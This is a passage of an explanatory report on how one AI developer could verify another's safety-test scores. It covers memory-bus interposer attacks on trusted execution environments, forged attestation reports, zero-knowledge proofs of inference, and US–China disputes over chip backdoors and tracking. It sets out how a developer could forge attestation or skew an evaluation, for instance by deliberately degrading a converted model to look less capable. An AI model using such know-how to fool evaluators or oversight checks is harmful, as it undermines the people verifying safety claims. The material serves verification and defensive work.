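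### The vendors' reply

Intel answered WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption. It did not plan to register either attack as a vulnerability, and it kept that position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can repair existing processors' memory encryption. AMD announced no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a group that included the Battering RAM team.

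Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to an article carried by Wombatech (2025), and none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says that "with a few keystrokes, those workloads are secure".

The exclusion is reasonable for most customers of a large cloud company. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who used to work on confidential computing at Google, as saying that trying to remove the host from the circle of trust was a bad idea. She thinks the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data. Schneier disagrees, saying that secure enclaves are meant precisely to withstand physical access.

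Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not claim that their chips can stop an owner with tools, and the machine's owner is B's main adversary. If A forged a report with an interposer, B could not complain that the chip had failed to work as specified. The Hacker News (2025) noted that there was no evidence of anybody using TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but that is little comfort because the victim of a forged report has no reason to investigate.

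### Six reasons to doubt AI chips

In a working paper for the research institute RAND that has not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues give six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips. These reasons also apply to the processors in the same servers.

They call the track record mixed at best, since individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly beaten the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. The figure excludes Nvidia, and it is hard to interpret because a high count may simply reflect a thorough search.

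Chip companies' security practices are another worry. Experts told Baker and colleagues that these companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel said its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and Nvidia had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region for security functions, which would be simpler to protect. Companies have a commercial reason for these choices, because security can make a chip slower or delay its release.

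The other three reasons would remain even if the companies improved. The Verifier may distrust the firms that designed and made the chip. An untrusted party may control the chip's surroundings, as A does in its data centre. And manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware after it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023. Replacing them at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

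Sales have grown quickly since 2023, so replacing every GPU now in use would cost more. But data centres replace their chips every few years anyway, so A and B could get a safer design that way if they were prepared to wait. Baker and colleagues say that such an effort may be feasible in the longer term, and that today's features might turn out to be secure enough. Given the interposer attacks, today's features seem unlikely to be secure enough for a test on A's premises.

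### What could protect B

Memory encryption that made the same data look different every time the processor wrote it would address the weakness directly, because an interposer could no longer recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had this property, but supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up the property to reach a terabyte on servers, and Chuang and colleagues say that strong encryption at that scale needs more research.

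In the meantime, Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode helps the processor detect altered data. It does not hide repeated values from a device that only reads the data, and Intel lists both generations among those that TEE.fail affects. When better processors arrive, B will still have to stop accepting the old ones, because A could sign with a key taken from any of them.

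Another approach is to accept a report only from a machine in a known, guarded building. Chuang and colleagues write that after TEE.fail, many blockchain projects turned to this approach or to lists of individual processors in secure places. Attestation reports do not normally show where a machine is. According to the Ritual engineer, a report from a TDX machine on Google's cloud contains no signature from Google confirming its location, so the engineer could run Google's published start-up firmware on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft's cloud adds such a signature, and Google was reportedly working on one.

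Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though the tools for it were not yet available when the engineer wrote. Such a statement is useful to a customer who trusts the operator, but it doesn't help B if the operator is A, because B already knows that A controls the machine and is worried about that control.

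A and B could instead rent a server from a cloud company that both accept. That company would be a go-between, as C was, but a less powerful one, because it would have to attack its own hardware to get the secrets. Using several companies would make the score more believable but would not remove the problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that running the same work with several operators strengthens integrity, because one honest operator can expose a false result. But each additional operator would hold another copy of the secrets, including A's weights, and could leak them.

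If the server has to stay with A, B needs evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras and tamper-evident enclosures, which show visible damage if someone opens them. Somebody B trusts still has to look for that damage, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors routinely check a random sample of the enclosures. B's staff would also have to make sure that A has not covered a camera or replaced its feed with an old recording. A would therefore be letting a rival's employees into the rooms that hold its most valuable secrets. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany the inspectors at all times, and A would presumably insist on the same.

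Proof of Cloud, a joint effort of several blockchain projects, sends human witnesses to confirm that a specific provider has a specific processor. The Ritual engineer writes that this is the only part of the scheme in operation, and that checking processors one by one does not scale. The cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring are still only planned. A witness can confirm only what was true on the day of the visit, so an owner who needs 15 minutes of access to the memory can wait until the witness leaves.

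## Can zero-knowledge proofs do without a trusted chip?

An attestation report is a claim about a machine, so anyone who can forge the machine's signature can forge the report. With a zero-knowledge proof, A can instead convince B of a claim about a calculation, such as that a score follows from A's committed weights and B's questions. B can check the proof without knowing what computer A used. A stolen signing key or an interposer would not help A, because the proof doesn't depend on a chip's signature.

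### How the proof works

A first sends B a commitment to its weights. This commitment later lets A prove individual facts about the weights without revealing the rest. A and B then write the agreed calculation as a list of equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which already has this form. For other functions, such as exponentials, the list refers to public tables, and A has to show that every input-output pair it used appears in the right table.

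Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its inputs X by the weights W to get Y = WX. B would need W to repeat every multiplication, so B instead picks random proportions for adding up the rows of W and the columns of X. This reduces a claim about millions of entries to a claim about one number, v = u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + … + uₘzₘ, where u is the mixture of W's rows and z the mixture of X's columns. If even one entry of Y is wrong, v is almost certainly wrong too.

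A and B then use a procedure called sumcheck to halve the sum repeatedly, with a new random number from B each time, until B is left with one claim about W and one about X. A proves the claim about W with its commitment. X is the output of the previous layer, so A and B repeat sumcheck on that layer, starting from the claim about X. They work backwards in this way from the model's answers to the questions. A masks the numbers it sends to keep W secret.

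B does not have to be online, because A can take the random numbers from a hash of everything it has written so far, whose output it cannot control. The result is a file that anyone can check later on an ordinary computer.

The equations hold for remainders after division by a large prime p. Two different numbers can have the same remainder, as 15 and 2 do when p is 13, and A could use such a coincidence to change the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that uses a prime just below 2³¹ for speed. Every equation in it therefore comes with limits that keep both sides below p.

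*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, B accepts. Soundness means that if the claim is false, B accepts with only negligible probability, whatever A tries with its limited computing power. Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing about the hidden values except that the claim is true.

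In the running example, A proves this statement:

*A knows weights W and a random number r such that c is the commitment to W made with r, and the model M with weights W, given the questions Q, produces answers that score v under the marking rule S.*

The public parts are c, M, Q, S and v, while W, r and every intermediate result inside the model stay hidden. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to fit the questions.

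### What B and A still have to trust

B no longer has to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia for the integrity of the score. The check still relies on the chips in B's own computer, but B chooses that computer and can repeat the check on machines from different manufacturers.

B still has to trust the cryptography. Sable relies on hash functions, as does FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. If somebody broke the hash function, A could forge proofs, although attestation depends on hashes too. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim survives one attempt at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

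Some proof systems also need a setup ceremony to generate public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. In the ceremony, several participants each contribute a secret and then delete it. A forger would need all the secrets, so B is safe if it takes part and deletes its own. The setup doesn't have to be repeated for every model. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), which dealt with image classifiers, needed one setup per architecture, regardless of the weights. Newer systems often avoid the setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) needed no trusted setup for its version of a DeepSeek model.

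Software errors are a more realistic worry than broken hashes. A mistake in the program that checks proofs, or a missing equation, could let A prove something false. Solberg had to add two checks per layer to close gaps like the remainder one described above. A mistake in the program that makes proofs could leak A's weights. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and no formal tools cover the program that makes the proofs.

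A proof system may also lack zero knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals a little of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them. By the same formula, a test of 1,000 questions with one proof each would give B about 3.6% of the encoded weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic did not address in this version.

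A proof doesn't protect the computers that make it. A's machines hold the weights in readable form while they work, so A still has to guard them against hackers and its own staff. If A rents the machines, it has to trust the cloud company or use a TEE.

### Keeping B's questions hidden from A

A has to run the model on B's questions to make the proof, so A can read them. B's score is still valid, because A committed to the weights first, but A can train its next model on the questions. B could take a fresh sample from a larger collection for each test. This works if the questions are cheap to write, but questions on dangerous biology need expensive experts, and B may not want to give them to anyone.

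Two cryptographic methods let A compute on questions it cannot read. With homomorphic encryption, B encrypts the questions, A runs the model on the encrypted data, and B decrypts the answers. With secure multi-party computation, A and B each split their secrets into random-looking shares. Several computers compute on the shares, exchanging messages throughout, and combine only their shares of the final result.

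Both methods add significant overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the overhead of multi-party computation to the messages the parties exchange. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* estimates that multi-party methods send tens to hundreds of gigabytes of data, orders of magnitude more than its own proofs require. A language model writing a long answer needs far more computation than an image classifier.

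Encryption alone does not stop A from running a different model on the encrypted questions. A proof that the encrypted calculation used the committed weights would prevent this, but the encrypted calculation is much larger than the original, and the proof would grow with it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes using the privacy mechanism itself for verification, which takes less computation. For a frontier model and a test with long answers, a TEE is still the only practical way to keep the questions from A, with all the weaknesses that a TEE has when A owns the machine.

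### Measured costs

Proofs of inference have become much faster. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an early system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.36 seconds to check.

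| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | Under 15 minutes | 183 kB (7-billion model) | 2.4 seconds (7-billion model) | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | 1,024 | About 9 seconds on one H100, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
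| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per second. Before the first proof, it needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but has not published its code. Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for its main operations, not a complete proof.

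Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, or about 90 times compared with faster standard software.

The proved model also differs slightly from the one developers normally run. Language models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the GPU program or the number of requests handled at once. Proof systems need a calculation that always gives the same result, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5 picked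 the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The conversion changed two newer models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 1.6 points.

Such a small loss hardly matters if A is honest, but a dishonest A could convert the weights badly on purpose to make the model look less capable in biology than it is. Anyone can check Solberg's conversion by repeating it and comparing the results, because the weights are public. B can't do this with A's secret weights, so A would have to prove the conversion too or release only the converted model.

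### What a frontier model would cost

Developers keep the size of their best models secret. Suppose that A's model uses 170 billion parameters for each token, ten times as many as Maverick, and that proving time grows in proportion. One H100 could then prove 11 tokens per second. If B has 1,000 questions and each takes 1,024 tokens including the answer, the test comes to about 1 million tokens:

1,024,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 93,000 seconds, or 26 hours on one GPU.

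This would cost about 65 dollars at 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, the price Solberg uses for a different GPU. B would receive 1,000 proofs. If they were no larger than Maverick's, they would total 19 gigabytes and B could check them in under five hours. They would probably be larger, and A's machine would need more memory. Even if the cost were 100 times higher than estimated, a large developer could easily afford the test.

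Answer length is a bigger problem than price. Many current tests let a model reason for tens of thousands of tokens or use tools over many steps. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens. Sable has proved 16,384 in one sequence, but it ran out of memory at 32,768 on a GPU with 96 gigabytes. Comparing each token with all earlier ones takes work that grows with the square of the length, and at 16,384 tokens this already makes up about half of Sable's work. These are limits of the present programs, and engineers can probably raise them.

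In 2023, the first practical proofs of training covered little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *zkDL* (2023) then covered neural networks, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL needs under a second to prove each training step for a network with 10 million parameters and 64 examples per step. Liang and colleagues cite two results from 2024: Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a small image classifier, and proving that training had respected a privacy rule took around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

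Suppose A trains its model on 15 trillion tokens, and that somebody builds a proof system for training as efficient as FlashProve is for inference. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading, because the model also has to work out how to change its weights. The proving time would then be

15 trillion × 3 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.1 trillion seconds, or about 130,000 years on one GPU.

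With 100,000 GPUs, A would need 1.3 years and about 2.8 billion dollars, on the order of 100 times the cost of the training itself. Extrapolating from zkDL's speed instead, and counting each example as a token, gives an estimate about a thousand times higher. No developer would pay either amount, and even the lower estimate assumes a system that does not exist.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving only how well the finished model performs, so the length of the training run no longer matters. Such a proof can support a promise about test scores but not one about training data or methods, because it reveals nothing about how A trained the model.

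### Checking only a sample

A could also commit to the weights after every training step and prove only the steps that B picks at random afterwards. If the run has 500,000 steps and B picks 1,000, the proofs would take about 260 GPU-years, which is expensive but possible. If A broke the rules in 1% of the steps, the chance that B would miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10,000. If A broke them in only 100 steps, that chance rises to about 82%. Sampling therefore works well for promises about the bulk of a run, such as its size, but badly for promises that A could break with a little extra training at the end.

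*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to inference. The model runs on its normal software, and the provider proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct within rounding error, so the model doesn't need a whole-number version. By default, each of three groups of checks has 105 samples. A provider that gets half of the work wrong has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of passing one group of checks undetected, and a chance of about 2⁻⁴¹ if it makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

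These settings are meant to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. Such a provider can get just under half of the calculation wrong in every reply and still pass. B faces a greater risk, because A might gain by changing only a few answers. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation by about 6.6. Song's complete proof covers a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song also lists part of the secrecy argument for the faster version as unfinished.

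### The binding problem

As with attestation, the evidence concerns only the weights behind the commitment c, and A chose which weights to commit to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list ensuring that the right model is being tested as one of the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's AI.

Proofs can partly close the gap between the tested model and the released one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. If B buys access to A's service under other names, it can ask for proofs that randomly chosen replies came from the weights behind c. A needs to prove only a small share of its replies, and at 94 times the normal cost per reply, proving one in 10,000 adds less than 1%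 to A's bill. B has to choose which replies to check after A has sent them, because otherwise A could use the tested model only for replies it knows it will have to prove. A would also have to serve the whole-number version of its model, or honest replies would fail the check.

However, as with an attested service, A could still run another model that B cannot see, for example for its own researchers or a government customer.

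Training data raise a similar difficulty. Even a full proof of training would show only that A's weights came from a committed dataset, not where the data came from. If A had promised to leave out certain biology papers, it could train on paraphrases that a search of the dataset would miss. Without a full proof of training, A could commit to a clean dataset that it never used.

The hardest promise for A to prove is that it did not do something. For example, A may have trained a second model on other chips and made no cryptographic commitment to it. Better cryptography would not help B here, because B lacks evidence of what A's chips were doing, and only hardware or people can supply that evidence.

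Scher and Thiergart describe a way to get this evidence, which they call compute accounting. Inspectors or location checks first establish how many AI chips A has and where they are. The data centre keeps a register of what the chips did, and B verifies the entries. A has kept its promise if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If B can verify 7 million of them, A could have hidden at most 200,000 chip-hours.

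B could verify a sample of the entries with proofs, but running the same work again would take much less computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, though they say that would be hard to achieve. Records of network traffic could also tie A's commitments to work that its chips did. For undeclared chips, B would depend on inspections, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective and point out that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

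### Combining proofs with TEEs

Proving a computation takes much more computing power than running it in a TEE, so an obvious design uses TEEs for most of the work and proofs for small, critical steps. A could train its model inside TEEs and then prove that the committed data contain nothing from a forbidden list. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* suggests that developers answer auditors by computing a function of the data privately and publishing the result with a proof.

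This design saves a lot of money but barely reduces how much B has to trust the chip. Only the attestation report connects the data to the training run. If A owns the server and forges the report, the proof about the data will still be valid, but A may have trained on something else. The design is useful when an outside company that both sides trust hosts the server, because the proof lets A answer B's questions about the data without showing the data to B.

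For a safety test, it is better to rely on the TEE for secrecy and on a zero-knowledge proof to show that the score is correct. B sends its encrypted questions to a TEE on A's premises, which runs the test and produces the proof. The public parts of the statement are now the two commitments, the model's architecture, the marking rule and the score, while the weights and the questions stay hidden. The TEE can produce this proof because it holds both secrets, whereas A alone would have to read the questions.

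If A breaks into the TEE with an interposer, A can read the questions but cannot fake the score, because it committed to its weights before the questions arrived. A's weights never leave its building, so A does not have to trust an outside host. B's remaining risk is that A trains a later model on the stolen questions. B would probably not notice the theft, so B should use new questions the next time it tests A.

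Short answers require a modest amount of extra computation, about 26 GPU-hours in the estimate above, and the protected mode adds a small slowdown. Engineers would have to extend FlashProve to hide the question and the reply, which it treats as public. This should be possible in principle, since *NanoZK* (2026), a system for much smaller models, already keeps the model's input hidden.

When long answers would take too much computation to prove in full, the TEE could run the whole test and commit to all the answers before B chooses some for proof. If A had falsified 50 of 1,000 answers and B picked 50 at random, B would catch at least one false answer about 93% of the time, with a twentieth of the computation. If a few questions decided the test result, the answer to each of them would need a proof.

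## Could Chinese developers trust attestation from US-designed chips?

A test that must keep its questions secret still needs a TEE, even if a zero-knowledge proof backs up the score. In most AI servers, that means a GPU from Nvidia and a processor from Intel or AMD, and all three companies must obey US law. Suppose one of the two developers in the running example is Chinese and the other American. If the Chinese developer is the Prover, its weights go into a US-designed chip, and it may fear that the chip will leak them or stop working on a command from abroad. If the Chinese developer is the Verifier, it may fear that the vendor or the US government helped forge the report it receives about the US developer's model.

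The public dispute over US chips in China is almost entirely about leaks and remote shutdown, even though attestation forgery is easier to carry out and harder to detect.

### The Chinese developer as Prover

To steal data, someone at the vendor would need to put harmful code in the signed firmware or a hidden circuit in the chip, then get the data out of the developer's building. The Chinese developer can hardly inspect the circuits, but it controls how data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a transfer of that size would stand out on a monitored connection. A machine with no outside connection could not make the transfer.

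However, the attestation report must still leave the machine to reach the US developer. Each of Intel's signatures uses a secret random number, and malicious firmware could replace that number with 32 bytes of encrypted stolen data. The signature would still be valid and look normal, but anyone with a copy of the signing key could calculate the number from it. Leaking a terabyte of weights this way would take about 31 billion reports, which makes it impractical. A single report could leak the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, but the thief would also need that copy, which the Chinese developer can keep in the building. There is no public evidence that any vendor's chips do this.

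A remote shutdown needs either a command that reaches the chip or a condition already inside it, such as a date or a counter. Isolating the chip blocks only the command. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes offline licensing, in which a chip uses up a licence as it computes and then slows down or turns off. Isolation would not prevent this. The developer would at least notice a shutdown immediately, but might never notice a leak.

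The Chinese side can look for evidence of both, because it has the chips. Laboratories can record months of traffic, reverse-engineer the firmware and run the machines with their clocks set years ahead. If they found a command that shut down every GPU of one model, other laboratories could confirm it by repeating the experiment, without having to trust China's claim. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because a backdoor could wait for a secret 128-bit code, and there are too many possible codes (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) to try them all.

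### The Chinese developer as Verifier

Someone with a false certificate or a copy of a real chip's key could forge a report without a backdoor in any chip, using a computer in the United States that no Chinese engineer will ever handle. Chinese laboratories could therefore take apart every US chip in China, find nothing wrong, and still have almost no evidence about whether the report was genuine. Better evidence would be the vendor's records of the keys it made, the logs of its signing system and the testimony of its employees, but the vendor controls nearly all of this.

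Forging an attestation also requires fewer people to keep quiet than hiding a backdoor in exported chips. A backdoor has to escape notice for years, in thousands of chips, while hostile experts examine them. A forgery takes the US developer and either someone with access to the signing system or an intelligence agency that has broken into it. The developer may not need their help, since it owns the machine and could extract a key with an interposer.

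A US Verifier checking a Chinese developer's report from the same type of chip has less reason to distrust the vendor, but it still has to worry that the Chinese owner used an interposer.

### What China has alleged

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed to stay below the US limit on performance. The CAC said that serious security issues with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light (TRT World, 2025). It noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

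None of these reasons is a finding about the H20. The lawmakers' proposal was not law, and the regulator neither named the experts nor described the security issues. The CNAS paper, published seven months earlier, gives an idea of what such experts were saying. It states that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that restriction and verification policies would need, and that some firms sell operating licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely. This claim is about what somebody could build with existing features, so it does not show that Nvidia had secretly built such controls into the H20.

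Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied in writing that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that Nvidia argued a kill switch would give hackers a way into the chip. That is a good reason for Nvidia not to want one, but a dishonest company would have published the same denial. Thubron, in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, thought the denial was unlikely to convince the Chinese authorities.

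The CAC does not appear to have published any technical finding since then. In July 2026 The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) still described Chinese regulators as concerned about the chips' possible security risks. The lack of a published finding is weak evidence in Nvidia's favour. China would gain a lot from publicly demonstrating a US backdoor, but an intelligence service that found one might prefer to study it quietly.

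Intel had faced similar accusations in October 2024, when the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the state, called for a security review of Intel's products sold in China. It complained of frequent vulnerabilities and poor reliability, and alleged that the US National Security Agency could use a system built into Intel's processors as a backdoor. The complaint about vulnerabilities has a solid basis, since independent researchers have published many of them and others have repeated the attacks. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that Intel planted a vulnerability for the US government. But a Chinese Prover would lose the same secrets through an accidental vulnerability as through a planted one, so the distinction matters less to the Prover than to someone judging Intel's honesty.

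### Location checks that use attestation

In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia had developed software to estimate where its GPUs are. According to TRT World, the software uses the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and measures communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a random number and gets the chip's signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Without the signature, a smuggler could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since networks are often slow and the owner can add a delay.

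Nvidia included location checks in a broader monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program that sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia confirms that the GPUs are genuine and unaltered using its Remote Attestation Service and the same reference manifests that a Verifier relies on. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* stresses that the tool is neither a GPS device inside the chip nor a remote off switch. According to daily.dev, the tool's code is open source, and attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

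So Fleet Intelligence is not the hidden backdoor that the CAC alleged, but Nvidia has moved quickly from offering it as an option to requiring it of some customers. Nvidia described the service as optional in December 2025, and Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release in May. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that by early November, cloud providers reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence of all "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. It will let operators confirm the GPUs' identities and locations for inspections by the US export-control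 office. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to companies that refuse.

Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that the draft accepts inspections, sworn statements from companies or a signal from the chip itself. The bill would let the government find diverted chips but not switch them off. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it connects.

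The industry is divided over whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

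The act is not yet law. By 11 November 2026, the Senate had added it and two other export-control measures to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. When the plan to use the defence bill emerged in July, Beijing denounced it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December. The head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

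### How export enforcement damages the evidence

Suppose the act passes and a Chinese developer has bought its GPUs through a middleman in Singapore. It keeps its safety promise and sends the US developer an honest attestation report. The US developer checks the certificate identifying the GPU with Nvidia, whose records show a sale to a company in Singapore. Nvidia would then have to report the suspected smuggling to the US government. This could happen even if the Chinese developer kept its machine offline, because the US developer makes the check.

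Some signature schemes avoid this by showing that a genuine chip signed a report without revealing which one. Intel used such a scheme for its earlier SGX processors. But the US government would have little reason to accept a feature that hides smuggled chips. Anonymous signatures would also prevent a Verifier from pinning the Prover's chips.

Firmware updates create another conflict. A Verifier should insist on recent firmware, but a Chinese Prover has reason to fear each new version, since a change in US law could mean that an ordinary security update also adds a location signal or a licence check. The Prover must either install the update and trust Nvidia's description of what it does, or refuse it and have the Verifier reject its reports.

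Enforcement would also give smugglers a reason to break attestation. At present, few people outside research and blockchain networks would profit from a key extracted from a GPU or its processor. Smugglers will pay for such keys once a signed answer can make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Nvidia could respond by revoking stolen keys and perhaps the certificates of smuggled GPUs. If it revoked those certificates, a developer that had kept its safety promise would fail attestation because its chips were smuggled.

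The CNAS paper argues for combining the two uses. It argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no backdoor or secret monitoring, and that TEEs could let an outside party verify how somebody is using a chip without enabling secret surveillance. This is a fair point about the design, but the paper also lists catching chips smuggled into China and verifying future international agreements as uses for the same family of features. A Chinese developer therefore has to consider who controls those features and what else the controller wants from them. Publishing the code of Nvidia's monitoring program does not resolve this concern, because Nvidia still runs the servers and issues the keys.

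### Government influence over the vendors

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel. The size of the stake matters little for attestation, because a shareholder does not get the signing keys, and a government that can issue legal orders does not need shares. A Chinese developer has more reason to worry about how the government got the stake. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board documents from a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the proposal for a negotiation, and the finance chief also received advice that refusing would have consequences. The full notes of the meetings remain sealed.

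In November 2026 President Trump told the *New York Post* that he had thought about a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) found no sign of a decision or earlier talks, though Primack cites a Semafor report that senior White House officials said to take the remark seriously. Trump spoke a day after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, allegedly under heavy White House lobbying. If the allegation is true, the government can influence who runs Nvidia without owning any of it.

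This evidence weakens the assumption that the vendor could refuse to forge a certificate. But it concerns public deals and appointments, so it does not show that either company would forge one secretly, which would require engineers to take part in the fraud and stay silent about it.

The US government also has a financial interest in Nvidia's Chinese customers. Under a rule from January 2026, the US Treasury receives a share of the proceeds from licensed AI chip sales to China, which Mint estimates at 15% to 20%. This gives the government some reason to protect Chinese buyers' confidence, but little money is at stake. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

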